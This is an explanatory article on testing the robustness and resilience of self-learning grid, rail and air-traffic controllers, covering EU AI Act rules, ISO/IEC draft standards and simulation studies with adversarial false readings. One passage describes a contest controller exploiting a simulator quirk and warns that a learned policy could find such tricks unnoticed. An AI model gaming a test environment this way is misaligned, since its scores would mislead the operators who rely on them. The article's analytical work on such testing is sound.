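# Measuring the robustness of self-learning systems in critical infrastructure, before and after deployment

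## Learning controllers and advisors, and what it means for them to keep working well

In infrastructure, a self-learning system is a controller or advisor that learned its behaviour from data or by trial and error. Engineers wrote the learning procedure, but not the rules it produced. Researchers and a few operators are trying out such systems on critical infrastructure, whose disruption would seriously harm a society, such as power grids, railways, air traffic, and water and cooling plants. Much of the appeal is speed. When a power line overloads, the operator may have only minutes to choose from thousands of possible remedies, and a trained system can propose one almost at once. But the system learned under a limited range of conditions, and the plant keeps changing after training ends. The problem is how to tell, both before and after the system enters service, whether it still works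 well under adverse conditions.

Evidence from real control rooms is limited. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, found tools for rearranging the grid at 13 transmission operators, the companies that run high-voltage networks. Most of these tools were still in test environments or gave the control room limited support, and only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning. The survey lists fragility when the network changes and vulnerability to disturbed data among the weaknesses of learned methods. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the deployment of AI-based decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy".

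### A switching advisor for overloaded lines

Suppose that an advisor watches a high-voltage grid and every five minutes recommends a switching action, or recommends leaving things alone. A human operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. The purpose is to relieve overloaded lines. Every line has a thermal limit, a current beyond which it overheats, and engineers express its loading as a ratio:

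ρ = current on the line / thermal limit of the line

At ρ = 0.9, a tenth of the line's capacity is unused. Above 1, the line is overloaded, and if the overload persists, the line may be disconnected (*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026). The power it carried then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn, so a local problem can grow into a blackout.

Switching helps because electricity spreads over whatever paths are open. In the usual simulation, a substation contains two busbars, metal bars to which lines, generators and consumers connect. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the paths at no operating cost, whereas a power station must be paid to change its output. The difficulty is the number of possible settings, which *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts at up to 2^N for a substation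 with N connected elements. Ten elements give up to 1,024 settings, and a grid has many substations. Much of the research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, and Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), the competition series that runs on it.

*AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes tasks of this kind as Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The grid's state at each step is everything about it that affects what happens next. The advisor receives only an observation, the part of the state that measurements and forecasts reveal. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark controller for the 2026 L2RPN contest, described in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*.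 It receives the flows, the switch positions, a one-hour forecast of demand and renewable output, and the dates of planned outages. The simulator also holds a schedule of surprise outages, which is part of the state but never of the observation.

In the example, an action is one switching recommendation. The policy, usually a neural network, maps each observation to an action. A reward follows each action. It is a number that the designers chose as a stand-in for good operation, such as the spare capacity summed over all lines. An episode is one run from a start state to a fixed end, such as the end of a day divided into 288 five-minute steps, or to an earlier failure. In the contest that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, an episode ends early when the power-flow equations have no solution, or when the generators cannot balance supply and demand within their limits.

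Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward over the H steps of an episode:

J(π) = E_π [ R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E_π is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. J(π) sums the rewards over an episode because a recommendation can look good at ten o'clock and leave the grid badly placed at eleven. But because J(π) is an average, a policy can score very well and still fail on the one day in a hundred that brings a storm, since that day contributes only a hundredth of the total.

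A high reward also doesn't guarantee good performance. If the reward counts only line loading, an advisor may score well by rearranging three substations every five minutes, which no control room would accept. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) uses four objectives drawn from operators' real criteria, including the number of switching actions and the worst line loading after the loss of any single element (N−1 security). One advisor can outperform another on loading but do worse on switching, so any claim about performance has to name its measure.

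### Who acts, and who goes on learning

A controller acts directly on the plant, while an advisor makes recommendations to a person who decides. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a range from human control with AI assistance, through joint decisions, to full AI control in which the human can still step in when something breaks. The difference affects what can be concluded from operating records. If the operator rejects four out of five recommendations, a week without incidents on the grid is mostly evidence about the operator, and nobody observes what the rejected recommendations would have done.

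TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses an advisor of this kind, though not a learned one. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that computes power flows for every layout in scope and then selects plans by optimisation. Operators consult it the evening before and choose among the plans themselves. The first deployed version draws on a fixed shortlist of plans, which the team revises less often than daily, for instance once a month. Computing new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar ones daily before they could trust them.

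Learned systems also differ in whether they keep learning after deployment. A frozen system keeps the policy it was deployed with, so its behaviour can change only when its inputs change. A continually learning system keeps adjusting its policy in service, so last month's test results may not apply to the current policy. Many practical systems fall in between, with a policy that stays frozen until somebody retrains it. Mussi and colleagues describe a railway use case in which a human supervisor watches an automated rescheduling system and identifies when it needs retraining. They also argue that energy systems need AI that adapts online to new conditions. Such adaptation would help with a changing grid, but it would also make earlier test results harder to rely on.

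The same terms apply to other systems. In railway dispatching, the state includes the position and delay of every train, the actions change routes, speeds, platforms or the order of trains, and the reward falls as passengers' delays grow. The Swiss network alone has more than 12,000 switches. In air traffic management, one assistant under development recommends how to split the airspace into sectors so that no human controller has too much to watch. A learning controller for plant cooling would set pump speeds, fan speeds and water temperatures, and its reward would typically favour low energy use within temperature limits. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared railways, air traffic and electricity and found that the decisions were similar but the consequences of a bad one differed by domain.

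### Performance, robustness, resilience and reliability

Performance is how well the system does its job at a given time, on a stated measure. Robustness is the ability to keep performance at its required level when inputs are disturbed or conditions change. The literature has no single definition of robustness, and laws and standards use their own wording. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on its purpose and on where it operates, because these determine which disturbances matter. A claim that an advisor is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a perturbation (the specific change to inputs or conditions) and a required level of performance.

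The sketch below uses invented numbers to show a performance score, from 0 to 100, over two hours on the example grid. The operator requires a score of at least 90, and customers lose supply if it falls below 60.

```
score
100 | *  *        *  *                 *  *
 95 |       *  *
 90 |-------------------------------*------- required level
 80 |                            *
 70 |                   *  *  *
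 60 |....................................... minimum level
    +---------------------------------------
      10:00             11:00             12:00
```

At 10:20 a bank of cloud cuts solar output and the score slips to 95. It stays above the required level, so the system was robust to that perturbation. At 11:00 lightning takes out a line, and the score drops at once to 70. It stays there for twenty minutes and then climbs steadily, reaching 90 again at 11:40. The system was not robust to the loss of that line. Its recovery is a matter of resilience, the ability to come back after performance has fallen, and the depth, duration and area of the loss measure it. The depth is 20 points below the requirement and the duration 40 minutes. The area between the curve p(t) and the required level is

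A = ∫ max(0, 90 − p(t)) dt = 20 × 20 + ½ × 20 × 20 = 600 point-minutes

*Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) divides such a curve into normal, degraded and interrupted operation; the forty minutes here were degraded operation, with no interruption. The same work uses the common, broad definition of resilience, which includes robustness as one component. Other researchers keep the two apart. The EU-funded AI4REALNET project, which develops and tests AI for grids, railways and air traffic, quantifies resilience by recovery after a perturbation, as a complement to robustness, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report from CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Separating them is useful in practice because an advisor may withstand nine disturbances in ten and never recover from the tenth, which a single combined score would hide.

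Reliability is the probability that the system gets through a stated period without failing. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) contrasts reliability, which is yes-or-no, with resilience, which is a matter of degree, and *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) ties reliability to a low probability of failure. Over the two hours in the sketch, the system succeeded if the failure threshold is 60 but failed if it is 90. Estimating a probability takes many runs, so this one curve is not enough. In a simulation with surprise outages, the controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 189 of 208 test scenarios, about 91 percent. This figure estimates reliability under the simulator's conditions but does not show how close the completed runs came to collapse.

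### Testing away from the plant and watching it live

Offline testing uses a simulator, a model or recorded data, while online monitoring runs on the live system and can use only what is observable at that moment. In a simulator, the tester can see the whole state, including quantities that no sensor measures. The tester can also run the same day with and without a lightning strike, and measure the strike's effect as the difference between the two runs. A grid collapse in the simulator doesn't cut off anyone's power.

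All of this depends on how well the simulator matches the plant, and the contest entry of Krame Kadurha and colleagues shows one mismatch. In the benchmark, a program causes the surprise outages by attacking lines region by region, but it does not start an attack if any attackable line in that region is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one chosen line per region disconnected when loading permits, which prevents some attacks. Lightning can strike whether or not a line is already disconnected, so any points this trick gains would not carry over to a real grid. This controller has no learned decision rule, and its designers describe the trick openly, but a policy that learned by trial and error in the same simulator could find something similar without anyone noticing.

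Testing in live operation removes the doubt about the simulator but brings other difficulties. Sensors fail and measurements are noisy. Each hour happens only once, so analysts cannot compare a stormy day with the same day without the storm. Deliberate perturbations put real customers at risk, which rules out most of the experiments that make offline testing informative. Analysts can study recorded data repeatedly without risk, but the records contain only the actions that somebody took. Viebahn and colleagues want to combine offline and live testing. Because day-ahead data usually contain forecast errors, they propose checking each plan again afterwards against snapshots of the real grid.

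### Four references for "still performing well"

Saying that a system "still" works well implies a comparison, commonly with an undisturbed run, a past period, another controller, or a fixed requirement. Suppose that the example grid has 42 minutes of line overload during a stormy week while the advisor is in service. This figure and the others in the example are invented.

| Reference | Overload in the reference | Rule for passing | Result for 42 minutes |
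|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed run: the same week in a simulator, without the storm | 12 minutes | At most double | Fail |
| Past period: the same week a year earlier | 30 minutes | No worse | Fail |
| Another controller: operators without the advisor, in a simulation of the same storm | 90 minutes | No worse | Pass |
| Fixed requirement: the operator's own limit | 60 minutes | Within the limit | Pass |

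The advisor did the same thing in every row. Comparing a disturbed run with an undisturbed one isolates the effect of the storm, so the undisturbed run is the natural reference for robustness. But an advisor that performs badly in both runs can pass. The comparison also needs a simulator, because in live operation the same week can't be repeated without the disturbance.

A past period is easy to use for comparison because the operator already has the records, but the comparison can mislead if there is drift, a change over time in the inputs, in the plant, or in the relation between action and outcome. In the part of the Dutch grid that Viebahn and colleagues studied, requests to connect solar parks rose sharply and the flow patterns changed. Across the country, the cost of paying generators to relieve congestion grew significantly within a few years. An advisor of constant quality would seem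 to get worse each year under those conditions, and would seem to improve on a grid that had just gained a new line.

Comparing a controller with another one removes the effects of weather and grid growth, since both face the same conditions. The result then depends much on which controller is used for comparison. In the L2RPN contest, the operating part of the score is zero for a controller that does nothing and −100 for immediate failure, so a positive value means only that the controller did better than doing nothing. Viebahn and colleagues compared their plans with no switching at all, and report that often quite simple plans cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. They also made a harder comparison, with the strategies that operators often consider, and report a significant improvement but give no figure.

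Judging an advisor against a fixed requirement doesn't take a simulator, historical data or a competing system. However, luck affects this comparison more than the others. The grid would stay within a limit of 60 minutes of overload in a calm week even with a useless advisor, and would exceed it in a severe enough storm even with the best one available.

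## What laws and standards ask to be measured

An operator can set its own fixed requirement, but laws and technical standards may also set one for systems that could endanger people. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act of 2024. It places its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them and sell them or put them into service under their own name. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life cycle. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its environment. The article sets no metric or minimum score for disturbances such as storms and failed sensors. It leaves measurement methods to future work, which the European Commission must encourage.

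### Which infrastructure the AI Act covers, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A learned grid advisor therefore falls under this entry only if it is a safety component. The EU changed the meaning of that term in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full amended text, under which a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems intended solely to assist users, optimise performance or automate a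 task, and leaves it to the provider to determine a system's purpose.

Software that advises operators on switching would then fall under the high-risk rules if sold as protection against overloads, but might not if sold as a way to cut congestion costs. However, the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. It is debatable whether bad switching advice endangers them when an operator can reject it. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

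The infrastructure entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't cover railways or air traffic. The EU's rail interoperability directive and, for unmanned aircraft, its civil aviation regulation are in Section B of Annex I, a list of older product laws. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to high-risk systems in products under Section B. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the rail and aviation laws, so those rules determine what a train dispatching system must demonstrate.

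Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Providers of grid advisors therefore do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. The preamble to the Omnibus lists delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the law.

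### Duties that continue after deployment

Article 15 separately requires developers of systems that continue to learn in service to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. If the example advisor retrains every month on the control room's records and rarely recommends splitting a certain substation, the records will contain few examples of that action, and the next version will learn even less about it. A small initial bias can grow this way without anyone intending it. The Act requires developers to mitigate such feedback loops but doesn't specify how to measure their strength.

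Providers must also carry out post-market monitoring, which the Act defines as collecting and reviewing experience from use in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The Commission has to publish guidance on it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The definition of a serious incident is more specific and, for infrastructure, requires a "serious and irreversible disruption" of management or operation. The forty-minute dip in the earlier sketch would not meet that definition, because the grid recovered. Even a blackout that ended by the evening might not, unless it also seriously harmed health, property or the environment. Reports of serious incidents will therefore include few of the near misses that an analyst needs for estimating robustness.

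Every update to a system that keeps learning could in principle require a new conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that the system meets the requirements. The Act avoids this by distinguishing planned from unplanned changes. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a continually learning system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them, so they don't trigger a new assessment.

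The provider of the grid advisor might document that it will retrain the advisor monthly on the latest 24 months of data, and that overload on a fixed set of test days will never exceed the original version's by more than 5 percent. Anyone could check an update against that commitment, but not against a statement that the policy "will adapt to changing grid conditions". A broader description lets the exemption cover more changes, but the Act does not specify how narrow the description has to be.

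### Four properties of a robust network

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, and uses four properties: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, explains all four, as does a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment.

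Stability, in the draft's definition, means that the output does not change under a specified perturbation. For the grid advisor, with policy π and observation x, a stability requirement could be

π(x′) = π(x) for every x′ that differs from x by at most 1 percent in each measured flow

An advisor that recommends splitting a substation when a line is at ρ = 1.04 should still recommend it when a noisy sensor reports 1.03. But a stable policy can still give bad advice. A policy that always recommends doing nothing is perfectly stable, and a good policy has to change its recommendation at some point as the grid goes from safe to overloaded.

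Sensitivity allows the output to vary, but only within a limit. It suits outputs on a continuous scale, such as the power that a controller draws from a battery:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ 15 MW whenever the solar forecasts in x and x′ differ by at most 10 MW

Here f is the controller's output in megawatts. AESIA illustrates the property with an insulin pump, whose dose must stay within the manufacturer's limits no matter how the inputs vary.

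Relevance is how much each input influences the output. If the advisor recommends reconfiguring a substation, the loading of nearby lines should matter more than a reading from the other end of the country. A human expert usually judges whether the influences make sense. According to the draft, this analysis holds for only one input at a time, and generalising from it amplifies the expert's own bias. Two good models may also rely on different inputs, so AESIA suggests settling discrepancies, for example by a vote.

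Reachability concerns sequences of actions, such as whether the grid under this controller can go from a state with every line at or below ρ = 0.9 to a state with ρ > 1 within an hour. Of the four properties, it comes closest to what an operator cares about, because it includes the grid's response to each action. It is also the hardest to check, because even a single ten-element substation allows up to 1,024¹², or about 10³⁶, sequences of settings over twelve five-minute steps. The draft recommends statistical methods for reachability only where the output space is small enough, since sampling can miss the sequences that lead to failure.

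Simulation tests can score stability and reachability, but the results also depend on how much of the input space the tests cover. In its guide, AESIA distinguishes local robustness, which holds around a tested sample, from global robustness, which holds over the whole permitted range of inputs. An advisor that is stable around last Tuesday's noon snapshot may not be stable around Wednesday's. AESIA recommends verifying both kinds of robustness and notes that local properties are easier to specify.

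### The draft standard for statistical tests

The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, is dated 8 December 2025. It is not yet an International Standard and may change. Formal methods can prove that no failure exists within stated limits. Statistical methods cannot prove this, but they can explore more of the input space and find counterexamples.

The draft describes two ways of deciding what to test. A top-down assessment starts from the domain of use, meaning the inputs and conditions the system was designed for, and divides it into parts to derive perturbations. For a grid, these parts might be weather, demand, planned outages and measurement faults. A bottom-up assessment starts from disturbances observed in real data, such as a sensor that sticks at its last value. The draft recommends the top-down approach at the start of a project, when no field data exist, and allows testers to refine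 the list during development as they observe problems. Testers must then test each perturbation separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Lightning and a stuck sensor can each be harmless alone but dangerous together if the sensor is on the line that takes over the load.

One of the draft's main measures is the performance drop. Testers carry out the same performance assessment under expected and unexpected conditions and compare the results:

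D = P(expected) − P(unexpected)

P is the score on a metric that suits the task, and the system passes if D is below a threshold. The other is the failure rate, which counts individual tests:

F = number of failed tests / number of tests

Testers typically measure F with pairs of inputs that differ only in the perturbation, such as 2,000 grid snapshots with and without noise on the measured flows. If the noise changes the advisor's recommendation in 60 pairs, and the test counts any change as a failure, F is 3 percent. F is the same whether the 60 new recommendations work as well as the old ones or all lead to a blackout. The performance drop would show the difference, but because it is an average, it could still look small if the other 1,940 cases went well.

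An average score can also change simply because some conditions become more or less frequent. Suppose the advisor scores 98 in calm hours and 80 in stormy ones. If 20 percent of hours are stormy, its average is 94.4. If 50 percent are, the average falls to 89, below the required 90, even though the policy and its behaviour in storms are the same. The draft treats a change in the mix of inputs as a matter of robustness. It also requires testers to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, which would reveal the low score in stormy hours from the start.

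The organisation must set thresholds before the test, basing them on the task, the domain, the specific use and existing good practice, and must justify its choice in its documentation. If it sets none at the start of the project, it must do so during development, using a baseline measurement of performance. Without this rule, a provider could measure a drop of 7 points and then declare 8 acceptable. Some measures in the draft, such as those based on how well a network separates different kinds of data or on the curvature of its outputs, have no absolute threshold and serve only to compare one network with another. The draft also includes methods that estimate the probability of violating a robustness property and compare it with a critical probability fixed beforehand.

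The draft has separate post-deployment rules for frozen networks and for those that continue to learn. For a frozen network, the main purpose is to check that current conditions still match those of the original validation. The organisation regularly collects data representative of current use and applies the original thresholds to them. For the grid advisor, this would also require a simulator, because operators reject some of its recommendations.

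For a network that keeps learning, the organisation must assess each updated version on both the updated and the previous data distribution, and record the results. Testing on the previous data can reveal that an advisor has adapted to summer and lost its ability to handle winter. The risk assessment determines how often to test. The clause on continual learning does not specify how far back the previous data should reach. It also does not require an update to pass before it takes effect, so a system that updates every night could operate for weeks between assessments.

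### Spain's guide and the unfinished European standard

AESIA's non-binding guide, revised on 10 December 2025, is meant to help providers until European standards are ready. It grew out of a Spanish pilot in which companies worked through the AI Act's requirements with the authorities. Its two worked examples are a detector of false police reports and a system for promoting employees. The list of metrics in its annex begins with classification measures such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. An engineer would have to adapt much of this to assess a controller.

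The guide recommends monitoring summary statistics, the distribution of the data and changes in how people use the system, even when the system is frozen. Providers should document minimum values for their robustness metrics and supply dashboards that show them. If a value falls below its minimum, the system should alert a person or, if necessary, shut down. The guide also recommends recording whether a fault came from the user, the system or a wrong assumption about the user. For a grid advisor, this record would help separate bad advice from good advice that the operator misapplied.

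The guide's part on systems that continue to learn covers both systems retrained in planned updates and those that learn automatically. It distinguishes two kinds of drift, using X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Data drift is a change in P(X), how often each input occurs, as when new solar parks make high midday flows common. Model drift is a change in P(Y|X), the outcome for a given input. A new power line causes model drift when the same flows and switching action lead to a different loading. According to the guide, retraining is often a remedy for both, but it isn't always feasible and can cause a network to forget earlier skills, so the guide also recommends metrics for forgetting.

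Its testing procedure is less strict than the one in ISO/IEC's draft. A provider sets objectives and metrics, plans and runs experiments, and analyses the results. If robustness is insufficient, the provider may improve the system, but may also change the metrics, the experiments or the data collection, and repeat until it reaches the goal. Fixing a threshold beforehand gives little protection if the provider can keep changing the test, because each repetition gives an inadequate system another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 5 percent per test, the chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

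The guide names prEN 18229-2, a European standard in preparation, as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. Once the EU recognises it as a harmonised standard, providers who follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) lists prEN 18229 as still being drafted in February 2026, with a vote forecast for 30 September 2026. It lists ISO/IEC 24029-2 as published but not harmonised, so providers who follow that standard cannot presume the same.

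### Who would set the permitted drop?

*Lost in Vagueness* criticises the Act for setting general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds. It questions whether general standards can settle which aspect of performance has to stay stable, or against which perturbations. The specialised standards it mentions are still in preparation and cover computer vision and language, so they would not help the provider of a controller. The paper proposes adding standards for each domain, with a list of relevant perturbations, and a shared collection of recommended tests that providers can help to update. It warns that providers may otherwise comply only superficially.

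The argument for general rules is that one threshold cannot suit both a chest scanner and a power grid. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, wants a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. General rules are also easier to develop and maintain. The critics' own evidence partly supports this position. They compare two systems that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system against six kinds of deliberate attack and the tuberculosis system on patients from a different country. If two medical image classifiers need such different tests, a standard for all of medicine would also leave much unspecified.

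In the earlier example, the storm raised the advisor's overload from 12 minutes to 42. The operator's limit of 60 minutes allows an increase of 60 − 12 = 48 minutes, while the rule "at most double" allows only 12. Suppose a second advisor has 40 minutes of overload without the storm and 75 with it. Its increase of 35 minutes is within the 48 allowed for the first advisor, but its total exceeds the operator's limit by 15 minutes. A threshold for how much performance may drop is therefore safe only for an advisor whose undisturbed performance is known, and it has to be derived from a fixed requirement, such as the operator's limit.

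Under the Act and the Spanish guide, the provider would choose the threshold. But the grid operator holds much of the evidence for it, including how long each line can carry an overload, how often such storms occur and what a disconnection costs customers. A software company could not calculate the 48 minutes without the operator's limit. An operator that builds its own advisor has all the evidence, but it also sets the standard for its own product. For critical infrastructure, Article 43 provides for an internal assessment by the provider, so no independent party has to approve the threshold before deployment.

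Defenders of general rules are right that no European text could contain the 48-minute figure, because it depends on one grid and one advisor. But a standard for electricity grids could specify which disturbances to test, require results in minutes of overload, and make the operator responsible for supplying the limit. ISO/IEC's draft does none of this. A provider could satisfy the draft's rule on thresholds by choosing a generous threshold early and writing its own justification.

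## Simulation tests with disturbed inputs

ISO/IEC's draft measures the performance drop by comparing a run under expected conditions with a run under unexpected ones. On a power grid, this in practice requires a simulator. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) made the comparison for learned grid control in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents for Real-time Congestion Management*, which proposes separate measures for robustness and resilience. They used the Grid2Op simulator and the IEEE 14-bus grid, a standard test network with 14 substations. They ran 35 episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, so a full episode covers 28 simulated days.

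### False readings on an unchanged grid

Every disturbance in the study changes the controller's observations, not the grid itself. Suppose a line's true loading is ρ = 1.02, but the controller receives a reading of 0.94. The controller detects no overload and does nothing, while the simulator continues with the true value, and the line may eventually disconnect. A disturbance can cause harm only by changing the controller's decisions. If the controller makes the same decisions it would have made with correct readings, the disturbed episode is identical to the undisturbed one, however wrong the readings were.

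The design separates failures caused by bad information from those caused by a hard situation, which operating records usually mix. But it leaves out a good deal, such as changes to the grid itself. When a storm brings down a line, a controller may perform badly even with perfect readings.

Three programs, which Tjhay and colleagues call perturbation agents, produce the false readings. The random one alters readings regardless of the effect, much as noise or a faulty sensor would. The gradient-based one estimates how strongly the controller's output responds to a small change in each reading, and favours the changes that affect the output most. The learned one is itself a policy trained to find changes that damage the controller's performance.

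### Six measures of robustness

The table gives the study's six measures of robustness in their simplest form. R is the total reward of an episode, T is the number of steps before it ends, a is an action and n is the number of actions. A prime marks values from the disturbed run.

| Measure | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reward loss | ΔR = R′ − R | Total reward with the disturbance minus total reward without it |
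| Changed actions | n(a′ ≠ a) / n | Share of actions that the disturbance changes |
| Action similarity | average of sim(a′, a) | Closeness of the disturbed action to the original, with 1 for identical actions |
| Survival time | T′ / T | Steps before the episode ends, relative to the undisturbed run |
| Reward per action | R′ / n | Average reward that each action earns |
| Weak-spot rate | harmful disturbances / all disturbances | Share of the disturbances that make the controller do worse |

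Any of these measures can mislead on its own. A controller may respond to a false reading by moving a different line at the same substation, with the same effect on the flows, and this counts as a changed action even though it does no harm. Action similarity would show that the two settings are close, but close settings can have very different effects if the one line that moved is critical. For both measures, the two actions have to come from the same grid state, because soon after the first changed action the two runs are in different states, where different actions may be sensible.

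Reward per action can fail to show that the grid has collapsed. In a hypothetical example, an undisturbed controller earns 400,000 points in 8,000 steps, or 50 per action. Under disturbance, the grid collapses after 800 steps, by which time the controller has earned 40,000 points, which is also 50 per action. Survival time shows the collapse, but a controller that keeps the grid close to collapse for the whole month still gets the maximum score.

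The share of attempts that hit a weak spot depends on both the controller and the search method. On the same controller, random changes to the inputs might hit a weak spot once in a thousand attempts, and a trained search once in ten.

### Recovery times and the area between two curves

For resilience, the study compares the reward curves of the disturbed and undisturbed runs. Degradation time runs from the start of the fall to the lowest point, and restorative time from the lowest point until performance is back. The area lies between the two curves:

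A = Σ |r_t − r′_t|

Here r_t is the reward at step t without the disturbance, and r′_t is the reward with it. The remaining measure, state similarity, compares the two grids, for instance their flows and switch positions. It can show that a controller has returned to its earlier reward with a quite different grid layout. An operator might want to know this before the next outage.

An invented series of eight steps shows how the area works:

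| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed reward | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Disturbed reward | 50 | 44 | 30 | 36 | 45 | 50 | 53 | 50 |
| Difference | 0 | 6 | 20 | 14 | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The fall takes two steps, from step 1 to step 3, and the recovery takes three. The area is 6 + 20 + 14 + 5 + 3 = 48. The last term is a gain: at step 7 the disturbed run is ahead, because a changed action left the grid in a better layout by chance. Subtracting that gain instead of adding it gives an area of 42. The difference is small here, but over 8,064 steps two runs may cross hundreds of times, and subtracted gains could then cancel most of the losses.

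Now suppose that the grid collapses after step 3 and never recovers. If the analyst compares the curves only while both runs last, the area is 6 + 20 = 26, little more than half the figure for the run that recovered, so the collapse looks milder than a temporary dip. If the analyst counts the missing rewards as zero, the area is 26 + 5 × 50 = 276, nearly six times the figure for the run that recovered.

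### What the tests found

The controller mostly kept more than 90 percent of its undisturbed reward and survival time under the random and gradient-based disturbances, but less than 30 percent under the learned disturbance. For a controller that would otherwise have completed its 28 days, 30 percent of survival time is a little over eight days.

A provider who tested only with random noise could truthfully report more than 90 percent and miss the weakness. The learned disturbance doesn't establish the worst case either, since a better-trained one might do more damage, and it doesn't show how often such failures would occur in service. Ordinary sensor faults don't depend on what the controller will do next, so the random test is closer to them, while the learned one is more relevant to an attacker who can alter measurements. An operator would need both results, with a different threshold for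 each. Even then, 35 episodes provide little evidence about rare failures.

The recovery figures are harder to use. In the published tables, the area between the reward curves does not rise steadily with the disturbance rate, although one would expect it to. The figures for the learned disturbance do not stand out either, even though it reduced the controller's reward by more than 70 percent. Early collapse may explain much of this. If a grid fails in the first week, there is only a short stretch of curve to compare, so the area is small. The episodes that last long enough to show a recovery are also the ones that the disturbance harmed least.

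Some of the presentation makes the results harder to interpret. Tjhay and colleagues define the reward difference as disturbed minus undisturbed, so a loss should be negative, but the tables seem to use the opposite sign. They define recovery times in episodes but report them in steps, and an episode may contain thousands of steps. They also write that recovery takes longer under the gradient-based disturbance, but this is not true of every column.

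None of this undermines the main result, since reward and survival time agree and the gap between 90 and 30 percent is too wide for a sign error to matter. But the recovery figures can't yet be used to decide whether a controller passes. A better report would first give the share of episodes that ended in collapse, then the recovery times for the others. In live operation, there is no undisturbed run to compare against.

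### Where recovery starts and ends

If false readings keep arriving throughout an episode, there is no clear moment from which to time the recovery. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by measuring robustness and resilience in separate runs. They study groups of controllers that learn to cooperate, in tasks that include voltage control on a simulated grid built from real data. In the robustness run, the disturbance u stays active:

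J_robust(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ r_t | u stays active ]

In the resilience run, the episode begins in the state s_u that the disturbance has left behind, and nothing further goes wrong:

J_resilience(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ r_t | start in s_u, no further disturbance ]

Both formulas average over many disturbances. The factor γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A controller can score well on one formula and badly on the other. Li and colleagues describe policies that recover from many kinds of bad starting states but go wrong under constant noise, because small errors keep leading to bad actions. They also describe policies that tolerate constant noise but can't recover from an unusual state, often because such states were rare in training. On the example grid, a policy of the second kind might run well with noisy sensors for months and then fail after a storm takes out three lines.

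Neither formula subtracts the undisturbed result, so a controller that normally earns a high reward may score well even if it loses a large part of that reward under disturbance. The figures are therefore suitable for ranking controllers on one task, but less suitable for measuring how much reward each one loses.

A recovery that never comes raises another problem. Zhao, Chen and Jin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Power Grids*, divide the grid into parts and add up their recovery times, but cap each at the length of the episode:

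TD = Σ min(τ_g, H)

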